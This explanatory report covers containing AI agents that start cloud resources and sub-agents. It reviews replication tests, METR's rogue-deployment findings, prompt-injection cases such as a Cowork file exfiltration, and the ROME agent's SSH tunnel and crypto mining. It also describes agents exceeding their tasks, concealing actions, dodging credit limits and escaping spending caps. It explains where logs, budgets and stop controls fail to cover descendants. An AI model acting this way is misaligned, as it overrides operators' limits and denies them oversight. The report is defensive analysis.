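# Containing AI agents that provision their own compute and spawn sub-agents

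## How an agent comes to run things outside its sandbox

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. Many agents can type commands into a computer, and some also have credentials for a cloud account or a means of payment. An agent with this access can start other things, such as a server, a program on a timer or a second agent. These often run on other machines and under other names, and they can keep running after someone switches the agent off. Containing such an agent therefore means keeping both the agent and whatever it starts within the limits its operator set.

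An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, so an operator can read it and list every server it will start. Ian Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An agent works out its steps as it goes, so an operator cannot read them in advance.

Operators usually run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that the agent is not supposed to leave. *AI escaped its sandbox*, an explainer for non-programmers, describes it as a virtual computer where the agent can access only that computer's files and the operator can restrict which websites it visits. The sandbox is often a container, a program packaged with the files it needs, which the host machine's operating system isolates from everything else on the machine. A virtual machine is stricter and has its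 own operating system.

Cloud providers outside the sandbox rent out computing by the second. A cloud function is a small piece of code that the provider stores and runs on its own machines whenever an event occurs, such as a clock reaching a set time. To use these services, a customer needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a service. Requests to create, change or delete cloud resources go through the control plane. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, gives creating a function as one example. The data plane handles what the resource does once it exists.

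A self-provisioned resource is a server, container, cloud function, account or paid service that an agent obtained itself. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent started to do part of its task. A descendant is any process, cloud resource or sub-agent that traces back to the original agent, either directly or through something else it started.

An agent can create a descendant outside its sandbox without leaving the sandbox itself. It sends a web request to the control plane, and the provider's machines create the descendant. From inside the sandbox, the request looks like any other traffic to an approved address. Approving an address doesn't make all traffic to it safe, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, learned when an outside researcher reported a flaw in its Cowork product. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains that Cowork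 had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers in order to work. A malicious file carried hidden instructions and an attacker's key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list.

Anthropic's engineers concluded that an entry on such a list is better understood as granting access to everything that anyone can do at that address. The incident involved stolen files, but the same reasoning applies to compute. If a sandbox allows traffic to a cloud provider's control plane, what the agent can start there depends on its credential much more than on the sandbox.

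### Four routes to new compute

Agents that run things outside their sandbox usually have permission to do so as part of their ordinary work. A coding agent starts a server to test its code, or an operations agent adds capacity because traffic has gone up. Foster describes an agent that monitors a cloud deployment and may provision resources by itself when it detects an anomaly. Companies are granting such access more freely than before. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

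An agent may also find a credential that nobody meant it to use. Developers often have keys stored in files on their machines, and a program running under the developer's account can usually read them. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt with malicious instructions hidden among its setup steps. The instructions were to read the file where AWS credentials are normally stored and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The exercise tested theft by an outsider, and Claude did not go on to use the keys, but it shows how easily the agent could reach them. In Foster's terms, a found key gives an agent the capability to start servers even if nobody has given it the authority, because the cloud provider checks only the key.

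An agent can also use outside services, whether paid or free. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recounts a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem by logging in to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The account had run out of credits. Opus noted that the scorer tested only the output. It then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that one. Wiblin thinks cases like this matter because models usually work under a compute limit and have to finish before the credits run out, which gives them an everyday reason to look for more compute.

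The last route is breaking into someone else's system. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion by what turned out to be OpenAI agents taking a security test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers' action log held more than 17,000 events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the agents' reach beyond their research environment as "unauthorized resource acquisition."

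Only the break-in route depends on a security flaw. When an agent has permission, finds a key or signs up for a free account, all the software involved works as designed. Leaving a key in a readable file may be careless, but the software that accepts the key has no bug, so patching will not stop an agent from using it.

### What keeps an agent under oversight

An operator controls an agent through a log of what it did, a limit on what it can use and a way to stop it. Inside a container, all three extend more or less automatically to the agent's descendants. If the agent starts a second program there, the operating system counts that program's memory and processor time towards the container's allowance, and shutting down the container kills both. A useful test for any descendant is whether the agent's log, limit and stop still apply to it. Outside the container they often do not, for reasons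 that vary.

An agent's transcript contains the commands it issued and the replies it got. If one of those commands started a server elsewhere, the transcript includes the command and perhaps a line confirming success, but nothing about what the server did next. Even the recorded actions can look innocent. Anthropic observes that after hidden instructions have steered an agent into leaking data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call." A tighter sandbox can make the agent even harder to monitor. Corporate customers asked Anthropic why their security software could not look inside Cowork. The virtual machine that kept Claude in also kept the monitoring out. Administrators can retrieve event logs after the fact, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

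Limits fail because each one covers only what it measures. An operator might cap how much an agent spends on its own model calls, or how much memory its container may use, but neither cap covers a server the agent rents. That server goes on the cloud bill, where quotas and budgets work by different rules and at different speeds. Foster argues that the problem is more than a missing setting. Operating systems enforce limits reactively, by killing a process that goes over, and an agent that calls paid services can run far past its budget before anyone learns of the cost. Foster wants enforcement that predicts use and intervenes beforehand, but he presents this as a research problem, not a tool that operators can install today.

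Stopping a parent agent does not stop a descendant that can run without it. Foster notes that agents may spawn child agents that outlive them, each with its own goal and accumulated context. Foster also notes that current models of how a process starts and ends provide no principled way to decide when to terminate such a system.

Requiring human approval for each step would mean that somebody had agreed to the server's creation, but that person may not have considered the request carefully. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. One approval can also cover many actions. A person who approves a command to create a timer has in effect approved every run that follows, but is prompted only once.

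### A scheduled function, step by step

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix an unreliable feed of market prices. The agent runs in a container and has an AWS credential that lets it create functions and schedules and assign roles to them. A role is an identity in the cloud account with its own permissions, and every function on Lambda, AWS's function service, runs under one.

At 14:00 the agent sends two requests to the control plane, one to upload a short piece of code as a Lambda function and one to schedule it to run every five minutes. The code fetches prices and calls a paid AI model to tidy them up, using a key stored in the function's settings. At 14:20 an engineer checks the result, is satisfied, and ends the agent's session.

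When the session ends, the model stops receiving input, so the agent takes no further steps. The container is also removed, at least in setups like the one Red Hat describes for Claude agents, where each session gets its own sandbox and the system tears it down on completion. If the credential was a token issued only for that session, as in Cowork, the engineer can revoke it without affecting anyone else's access.

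At 14:25 the provider's scheduler runs the function again. The function acts under its own role, using temporary credentials that AWS issues for it. Neither step uses the agent's token, so revoking the token doesn't stop the function.

CloudTrail, AWS's audit service, separates management events (control-plane operations) from data events (operations on or in a resource). Trails record management events by default, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. The two requests from 14:00 are management events, so the next morning they are in the log under the identity the agent used. If the agent had its own identity, an investigator can search for that name to find its descendants. If it borrowed the engineer's key, the entries carry the engineer's name, and nothing in them separates the agent's work from the engineer's.

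Each run of a function, however, is a data event, and AWS does not log most data events by default or show them in CloudTrail's event history. A customer who wants to know who invoked a function has to turn that logging on first, as AWS re:Post's *How do I see who invoked my Lambda function?* explains, and pay extra for it. At one run every five minutes, the function runs 288 times a day, or 8,640 times in a 30-day month. With the default settings, CloudTrail would hold two entries about its creation and none about those runs. The function's printed output can go to a separate logging service if its role permits. If the code created further cloud resources, those requests would count as management events, but they would appear under the function's role. To connect them to the agent, an investigator would have to trace the role to the function, and the function to the request at 14:00.

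The budget splits in a similar way. Say the company had capped the session at $50 of model use, which covered only the agent's own use and stopped mattering at 14:20. The function's computing time is charged to the company's AWS bill, where it may be too small for anyone to notice. Its calls to the paid model are charged to whichever account owns the stored key. If each run costs two cents, the monthly total is $172.80, more than three times the session's cap, and an AWS budget would not include any of it if the model belongs to another company.

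The stop button stopped the agent but not the function. To stop the function, somebody has to know it exists and then delete it, delete its schedule, or remove the role's permissions. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in US-EAST-1*, which gives advice on surviving outages, explains that when the control plane is impaired, running workloads generally carry on, while attempts to create, change or delete resources can fail. That helps keep a web shop online, but it hinders anyone trying to shut down an agent's descendant in a hurry.

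The example involves no misbehaviour, and the engineer may well have wanted the function to keep running for years. But a function the company wants leaves the same two log entries as one that everybody has forgotten.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

Press coverage of the Hugging Face attack used phrases like "rogue AI" and "escape" for several different things. In an October essay, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system exposed to the internet, by technical means or by trickery, much as human criminals do every day. Sourbut judges that AI systems have already broken in and broken out, and that full escape and insider infiltration are still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

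*AI escaped its sandbox* helps distinguish breaking out from full escape. An agent breaks out when it finds a way to interact with the system beyond what the designers intended. Many readers take "escape" to mean something much larger, in which an AI copies itself to other servers and runs there independently of the organisation that built it. That is the natural reading of full escape, and it is close to what researchers call autonomous replication. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) offers an idea related to the insider type. It urges government agencies and other high-stakes users to treat AI models as potential insiders, because a model can do damage with access they deliberately gave it.

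Self-provisioning can fall into any of these categories, depending on how the agent gets the compute and what it uses it for. An agent that takes over another company's server has broken in. One that uses a stray key to run code where its operator had forbidden it has broken out, even if it exploited no software flaw. Full escape would require self-provisioning almost by definition, since a copy of a model needs a machine to run on, and someone must pay for that machine or not notice that it is being used. An agent that uses its legitimate cloud permissions to set up something its employer would have refused is closest to the insider.

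Like most of what agents start, the price-feed function belongs to none of the four. But the session's log, limit and stop button did not cover it any more than they would have covered a hostile program. An alarm for intrusions would not have gone off, because there was no intrusion.

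## 2023 to early 2026: from tests of resource acquisition to the ROME case

The first kind of self-provisioning that researchers tested was full escape, which Sourbut still counted as hypothetical in October 2026. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave outside researchers an early version to probe for dangers. One group, ARC Evals, built agents on that version to see whether they could acquire money and servers and keep themselves running. ARC Evals later became METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do.

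Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, described an ability they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can, without human help, make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

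The definition does not require the system to steal its own weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy. Kinniment and colleagues left theft out on purpose because someone else might steal or leak the weights, and they wanted a threshold that would still be useful for judging the risk if that happened. They were concerned about scale, because once copies multiply outside human control, an evaluator has to consider what the system could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

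### What agents could do in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4, an early version of GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and set each of them 12 tasks. All four could type commands into a virtual machine, and three could also browse the web and hand work to sub-agents. The simplest agent's prompt gave it the ultimate goal "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible."

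Human overseers reviewed actions that would affect the outside world and simulated some of the results. When a model refused a step, they replaced the refusal with an agreement to proceed, because they were testing ability rather than willingness.

The agents completed nine of the 48 runs. All four agents found a password in a file system, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included all those that involved renting a server, setting up a wallet or staying online.

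Most of the failures were mundane. In one task, the agents had to use an AWS account to install GPT-J, a freely available language model, on a rented server. One agent started a large server and downloaded relevant code, but got no further. Another did not try a smaller server, a third delegated the work badly, and the fourth did not save the key it needed to log in.

Opening an account was even harder. In a simulated phishing attack on a consenting student, a GPT-4 agent needed somewhere to host a fake login page. It had a working email account but tried to register with two hosting companies using a made-up address. It gave up on the first when it met a security check, and on the second company's site it kept clicking the wrong part of the page. Because agents had often failed at sign-up, Kinniment and colleagues supplied ready-made accounts for most of the tasks, so the low scores of 2023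 came from a test that had already removed one of the main obstacles.

The agents were no better at staying online. One task required them to make the program running the agent restart within five minutes if it stopped. The Claude agent guessed the program's location incorrectly, then issued a command to kill it as a test. If the real program had been on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down. Agents that worked through sub-agents often failed to pass on account credentials, apparently without accounting for the sub-agents being unable to see them.

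Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own. They also said their tests could not rule out replication by the next generation, because better supporting software or further training might suddenly fix failures like repetitive loops. The scores are for models from the spring of 2023 and provide little evidence about current ones.

### Tests of copying and of staying online, 2024 and 2025

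METR (2024) returned to the subject in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which traces how self-copying agents might emerge and cause harm. Authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of the post. Even so, METR gave lower priority to a separate test threshold for replication, preferring to measure adaptation and general autonomy. This makes some sense, because an agent that can handle most long and messy jobs can probably rent a server too.

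A month later, a team at Fudan University reported that AI systems had already replicated themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes tests of two systems, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The Llama system created a live, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the Qwen system in 90%. The team also reported that the systems could copy themselves to avoid a shutdown and could create a chain of copies, and warned that this might lead to an uncontrolled population of AIs.

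The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), extended the test to 32 systems. Eleven succeeded, and more capable models generally did better. The Fudan team noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used similar tasks and judged the risk from their own models to be minimal.

These results don't contradict METR's, because they concern a much smaller achievement. A live copy covers part of one item on Kinniment and colleagues' list, installing oneself on a machine. It does not show that the system could earn the money for the machine, get past a provider's sign-up checks or keep the copy running once somebody wanted it gone. Anyone can also download the weights of both models in the first study, so nobody had to steal them. The Fudan experiments are good evidence that copying itself was no longer much of a barrier by late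 2024. The "uncontrolled population" would require all the other steps as well, so the experiments are only weak evidence for it.

In April 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published *RepliBench*. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, separately test whether a model can obtain resources, copy weights out of a developer's systems, get a copy running on new compute, and persist there for long periods.

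The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 task families, and nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. A pass meant a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time meets it if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.93^10 is just over one half). An agent trying to escape detection might not get ten attempts, and it would have to complete several steps in a row.

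By then, starting a server at a cloud provider had become routine for models, unlike in 2023. They could also copy weights out of systems with simple security and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled with the identity checks that some providers require of new customers and with setting up agents that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues judged that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving quickly.

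### Where capability stood in 2026

By 2026 METR was asking a slightly different question, about rogue deployments inside AI companies. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Inside an AI company, such a group would not need to earn money or pass an identity check, because it could use the company's own machines.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments at these companies.

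METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled for the same assessment, reports that some incidents came close to the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, but that making one robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

METR had in mind a fairly ordinary motive for a model to seek extra compute. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to be very aggressive about solving a problem, or at least about convincing people that they have solved it. Such a model has a reason to look for more compute under the limits that Wiblin described. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating.

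The list contained 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents that accompany its models), 18 from METR's own capability tests, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Claude Mythos Preview accounted for 13 of the incidents. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the incidents happened while agents were trying to do something else.

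In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent in these incidents managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44.

This is mildly reassuring about detection, but monitoring transcripts has a limitation that matters for descendants. An agent's transcript does not cover what its servers do later, so monitoring it can catch a rogue deployment as it begins but helps much less if everyone misses that moment. METR also relied mostly on public reports, and says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

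In both METR's spring 2026 assessment and the British test of 2025, agents could start things but had trouble keeping them going against opposition. This is the best available account of their ability in early 2026, but it probably understates their ability in December. By July, OpenAI's test agents had created resources outside their sandbox, and developers have released stronger models since.

### The ROME incident

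*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about software for training agents, describes an agent that apparently took computing power for itself outside any test of that behaviour. Wang, Xu and colleagues, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, posted the paper on 31 December 2025 and revised it on 4 January 2026, before any of METR's 2026 findings. The account takes up a few paragraphs, and hardly anyone noticed it until the press reported it in March.

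Whatever happened during ROME's training did not require a leading system. The model is small, with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active at a time, and the team adapted it from Alibaba's Qwen3. It solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, solved 69.6%.

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task in a sandbox, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Let It Flow* describes a sandbox manager called ROCK that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. ROCK gives each task its own sandbox, limits each sandbox's network access and passes traffic through a proxy that enforces rules on outgoing connections. These containment measures are reasonable as described,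 but Wang and colleagues do not say whether the proxy's rules were in force at the time of the incident, or how the traffic got past them.

The first warning came from outside the training system, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

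The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The team found in the model's logs for those episodes that the agent had initiated the tool calls and code that led to the traffic.

Wang and colleagues single out two actions. The agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside Alibaba Cloud that gave an outside computer a way in. It also used graphics processors (GPUs), the main chips used in AI training, to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

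ROME's mining diverted time on GPUs that the team had already allotted to its training work, and ROME did not buy or rent anything. A quota limits how much of a resource an account may hold, so it would not have stopped an agent from misusing machines the account already held. A control on new purchases would not have detected the misuse either. The firewall could catch the mining because the miner had to communicate with outside systems.

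The logs contained the evidence all along, but Wang and colleagues report that they searched them only after the alerts came in. They do not say whether anything the agent started outlived its session. The processes probably did not run for long afterwards, since the traffic kept coinciding with particular episodes.

Wang and colleagues briefly explain the behaviours as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" under reinforcement learning. In AI safety, an instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as getting money often does. But "instrumental" could also mean only that the mining came about through the agent's use of tools. Wang and colleagues do not give a mechanism for either reading. They do not show that mining raised the agent's score, or that the agent had any plan for the proceeds.

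Training can preserve useless actions because it reinforces much of what an agent did in a high-scoring attempt, including steps that didn't contribute to the score. That might explain why mining persisted across runs, but not why it started. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says that the agent mined to achieve a high score, then says that the trigger for the mining is unclear. The evidence doesn't establish the first claim.

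In response, the team sorted the problems it found in its logs into three categories: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It collected and generated scenarios for each category and built a red-teaming system that planted hazards in ordinary tasks. For example, a code-editing task might include a shortcut that requires changing protected system files. The team then produced examples of an agent completing the tasks safely for later training.

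All of these measures are meant to change the model's goals or which requests it accepts. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* and Live Science both reported that the researchers had also added tighter restrictions, but the team's description of the incident and its aftermath mentions no new network rule, permission or limit on GPU use. It also includes no test of whether the safety training stopped the mining, so the firewall is a more useful example for operators who want to prevent a repeat.

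### Doubts about the ROME account

Wang and colleagues did not publish a transcript of the incident or the task prompts. They also did not report how many episodes were involved, how long the mining lasted or who controlled the outside computer. Readers therefore cannot check their interpretation of the logs.

Later coverage has not filled the gaps. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment. The OECD's incident database has an entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), but an AI system generated the summary from press coverage, so it does not independently confirm the incident. In *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*, heise online reports that the researchers ruled out a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an outsider hides in material the agent reads. Wang and colleagues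 claim only that the task prompts did not request tunnelling or mining. Hidden instructions could still have arrived in a file or a web page.

ROME is also missing from METR's list of incidents, whose public sources were all Anthropic or OpenAI documents. METR does not explain the omission, but it included only incidents with enough published detail, and the ROME account might well have too little.

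It is not certain that the model was ROME. A commenter on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the incident appears in the paper's section on preparing training data, which comes before the section on training. During that preparation, the team ran various agents on different language models and recorded their behaviour for ROME to learn from, so one of those agents could have been responsible. But Wang and colleagues refer to reinforcement-learning records and say that the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and it is unclear from the paper which is right.

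A commenter replying to sfv in *sfv's Shortform* argued that the tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker exploring the system. The commenter suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. Coding agents install packages all the time, and this would explain why the alerts coincided with the agent's sessions, as the team observed. The agent would then have initiated the command that led to the mining without intending to mine.

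This is a strong objection to the claim that the agent wanted money, but it matters less for containment. A program that an agent installs is still a result of the agent's actions and can use whatever network access and GPUs the sandbox allows, so the operator would need the same firewall either way.

Some readers questioned whether the episode happened at all, partly because a detector of AI-written text flagged that passage of the paper and hardly any of the rest. Such tools can be wrong, and the team may have used a chatbot to write up a real incident. A later post on X, which a commenter on the LessWrong thread attributed to the Alibaba team, raises a more serious challenge. According to the post, the model was supposed to investigate unusually heavy processor use on a server as a security audit, but it went off course and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious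 process scenario".

If that is correct, the agent was in effect planting evidence for its own investigation, and the mining is not evidence of whether agents seek resources, though it would still have been unauthorised and used GPUs meant for training. But the post does not explain the tunnel, and a single audit task does not easily explain violations that recurred across several runs. The quotation is also second-hand. There is better evidence that a model used its operator's GPUs without permission than there is for any explanation of why, including the team's own.

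## Late 2025 to 2026: sub-agents, runaway loops and shared budgets

When Kinniment and colleagues tested agents in 2023, the agents often gave sub-agents tasks that needed a login but didn't pass the login on. By 2026 delegation was an ordinary feature of commercial coding agents, and operators had begun to worry about how many sub-agents a single request might start. These sub-agents usually run inside the operator's own session, so they are the easiest descendants to log, limit and stop, but a limit that works for one agent can fail for a group.

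### How a parent agent starts a child

In Claude Code, the model starts a sub-agent by calling a tool, just as it does to read a file or run a command. The tool is named Agent, and the model supplies a text prompt describing the job. The surrounding software, often called the harness, then opens a new conversation with a model and gives it that prompt. According to Anthropic's developer guide, Claude decides on its own when to start sub-agents and how many. A developer can define specialised sub-agents beforehand, such as a code reviewer, but Claude can also use a built-in general-purpose one.

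The child normally starts without the parent's conversation. If it needs a file path, an error message or an earlier decision, the parent has to include that in the child's prompt. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

A developer can list the tools a sub-agent may use, and a sub-agent with no such list gets every tool available to sub-agents. Built-in sub-agents also inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Credentials are harder to control. A sub-agent that can run shell commands starts in the parent's working directory on the same machine, so it can generally read the same stored keys as the parent unless the operator isolates it further. A sub-agent that can only read and search files might still find a key, but it would have no tool for using the key.

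By default the child works in the background, and the parent waits only when its next step depends on the result. Only the child's final message goes back to the parent. The child's commands and their output stay in a separate transcript, so an operator who reads only the parent's transcript sees only a summary of the child's work. The harness labels the child's messages with the call that started it, so a monitoring program can link them to that call.

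A sub-agent can start its own sub-agents, so, as Anthropic puts it, "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents." Developers can cap how deeply sub-agents nest, how many run at once, and how much the whole query spends. Another setting ends a sub-agent after a fixed number of turns. None of these settings measures elapsed time. In Anthropic's example, the developer turns nesting off, allows five sub-agents at a time and stops the query at an estimated $5. If Claude tries to start a sixth while five are running, it receives an error message.

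The harness applies these caps whatever the model does, which makes them stronger than instructions. Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so in one configuration Claude Code adds a line telling it not to use the Agent tool unless asked. Anthropic says such a line only steers the model, and advises developers to set the caps as well.

Nesting in Claude Code dates from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic turned it on by default with a maximum depth of five, according to Kno2gether, a third-party guide. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a single setting for maximum depth. OpenClaw, another agent product, combines a maximum depth with a limit of five active children per agent by default. An agent at the maximum depth does not get the tools for starting others.

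An agent with a shell can get around such limits. Claude Code can run unattended from the command line with a written prompt, so an agent could start a separate session itself. Anthropic's spending cap covers one query and would not include that session. The caps are therefore reliable for sub-agents started through the Agent tool, but not for everything an agent might start.

### How fast a tree of agents grows

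Suppose every agent starts b children, down to depth d, with the original agent at depth 0. There are b agents at depth 1, b² at depth 2, and so on. For b greater than 1, the total is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

This holds because multiplying the sum on the left by b and subtracting the original sum cancels everything except b^(d+1) − 1. That difference also equals b − 1 times the original sum.

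With five children per agent and a depth of three, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. At a depth of five, it has 3,906. The limits would permit trees this large, but most tasks need only a few helpers, so real trees will usually be far smaller.

A limit on each agent does not cap the tree's total usage, because every new agent brings a new allowance. If each agent may spend $2, a tree of 156 agents can spend $312 and a tree of 3,906 can spend $7,812 without any agent exceeding its limit. A limit on active children, like OpenClaw's, caps the size of the tree at any one moment, but a parent can start another child whenever one finishes. Over a day, the total number of agents could be much larger than the formula gives.

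Limiting a whole tree of agents requires a shared counter. Claude Code's spending cap uses one, counting model requests from all sub-agents towards the same total. Like other caps on model use, it does not cover servers that a sub-agent rents.

Limits on depth and number also don't prevent repetition. Two agents can run up a large bill just by continuing to answer each other.

### The $47,000 loop

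*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a widely repeated story from late 2025 about a runaway loop. An engineering team had deployed a research system with four agents, two of which began asking each other for clarification. The exchange ran unnoticed for eleven days, until the team received a $47,000 bill for model use. The system had no way to halt the agents or cap their spending, and nobody was monitoring the cost.

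Ye and Tan cite a TechStartups article of 14 November 2025 by Teja Kusireddy, which Goryachev describes as a report of Kusireddy's own account. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the same events to a company called GetOnStack. The story therefore seems to rest on one first-hand account. GetOnStack was developing a product to prevent such loops, with spending limits and a cap on repeated exchanges, and ZenML warns that the account is also a sales pitch. Neither ZenML nor Ye and Tan provide an invoice, a log or confirmation from the company that sent the bill.

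The published weekly costs also don't add up to $47,000. ZenML lists $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658. That leaves $21,342 unexplained, even if the loop caused all the spending in those four weeks. Later charges might account for the rest, but ZenML does not mention any. *Claude Code v2.1.172*, an article about nested sub-agents, gives the same total in a different story, in which a financial services team received a $47,000 invoice after three days with 23 sub-agents.

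The loop is plausible but poorly attested, and the exact cost deserves little weight. ZenML observes that existing tools and ordinary engineering practice, such as a timeout or a spending limit, could have prevented it. A cap on depth or on the number of agents would not have helped, because the loop involved only the system's original four agents.

### Limits that child processes inherit

Operating systems can already limit a whole tree of programs on a single machine. Linux arranges processes, or running programs, in a tree of control groups (cgroups), and a limit on one group applies to everything in it and in the groups below it. A new process begins in the same group as the process that started it, so an agent's child processes share its allowance.

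*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for memory. If a group passes a soft threshold, the kernel slows it down and tries to recover memory. If it passes a hard limit, the kernel starts killing processes. An operator can also freeze every process in a branch of the tree, or kill the whole branch with one command that catches processes still being created. This matters for agents because an operator killing processes one at a time might miss a child that started in the meantime.

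All this works only if the same kernel runs both the parent and the child. When a process requests a server from a cloud provider, the local kernel counts only the small program that sent the request. The server runs under a different kernel, so killing the local branch leaves it running.

Even on one machine, it is hard to choose a sensible resource limit for an agent. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on 111 software-repair tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash, and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 144 runs had its own container with no resource limits, and the team recorded processor and memory use every second.

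Memory was the main constraint on how many agents could share a machine. Claude Code itself used a steady 185 MB or so, but the commands it ran often pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times as much. Past runs were a poor guide to future ones. An agent given the same task three times took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and wrote three different solutions.

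Setting the memory limit at peak usage leaves more than 90% of the memory idle almost all the time. If the limit is near average usage, the kernel kills processes during a burst, and the agent may lose all its work so far.

Zheng and colleagues also found that agents ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 28 of the 33 Haiku runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs. The longest series had 56 repeats. Repeating a test is a normal part of fixing code, and a loop detector that halted every agent at its third repeat would have interrupted 136 of the 144 runs. A useful detector therefore has to check whether the agent is making progress as it repeats a test.

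The team's controller, AgentCgroup, puts each shell command in a temporary control group below the agent's own. A wrapper around the shell creates the group, moves the command into it, records the command's peak memory use and then removes the group. When memory runs short, small kernel programs slow down or freeze low-priority commands instead of killing them. The agent can declare in advance that a command will need a lot of memory. If the kernel kills the command anyway, the wrapper sends the agent a message with the reason and a suggestion to try something smaller.

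To test the controller, Zheng and colleagues replayed the memory records of three agent runs at 50 times their original speed. The runs needed about 1,233 MB in total but had only 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one run without the controller, but all three finished with it, and the high-priority run took only 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the controller cut the high-priority run's 95th-percentile memory delay by 29%.

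Neither test involved a live agent, so the tests provide no evidence that agents would declare their needs accurately or respond sensibly to the messages, although that exchange is the most novel part of the design. The prototype also relied on Linux kernel changes that the kernel's maintainers were still reviewing.

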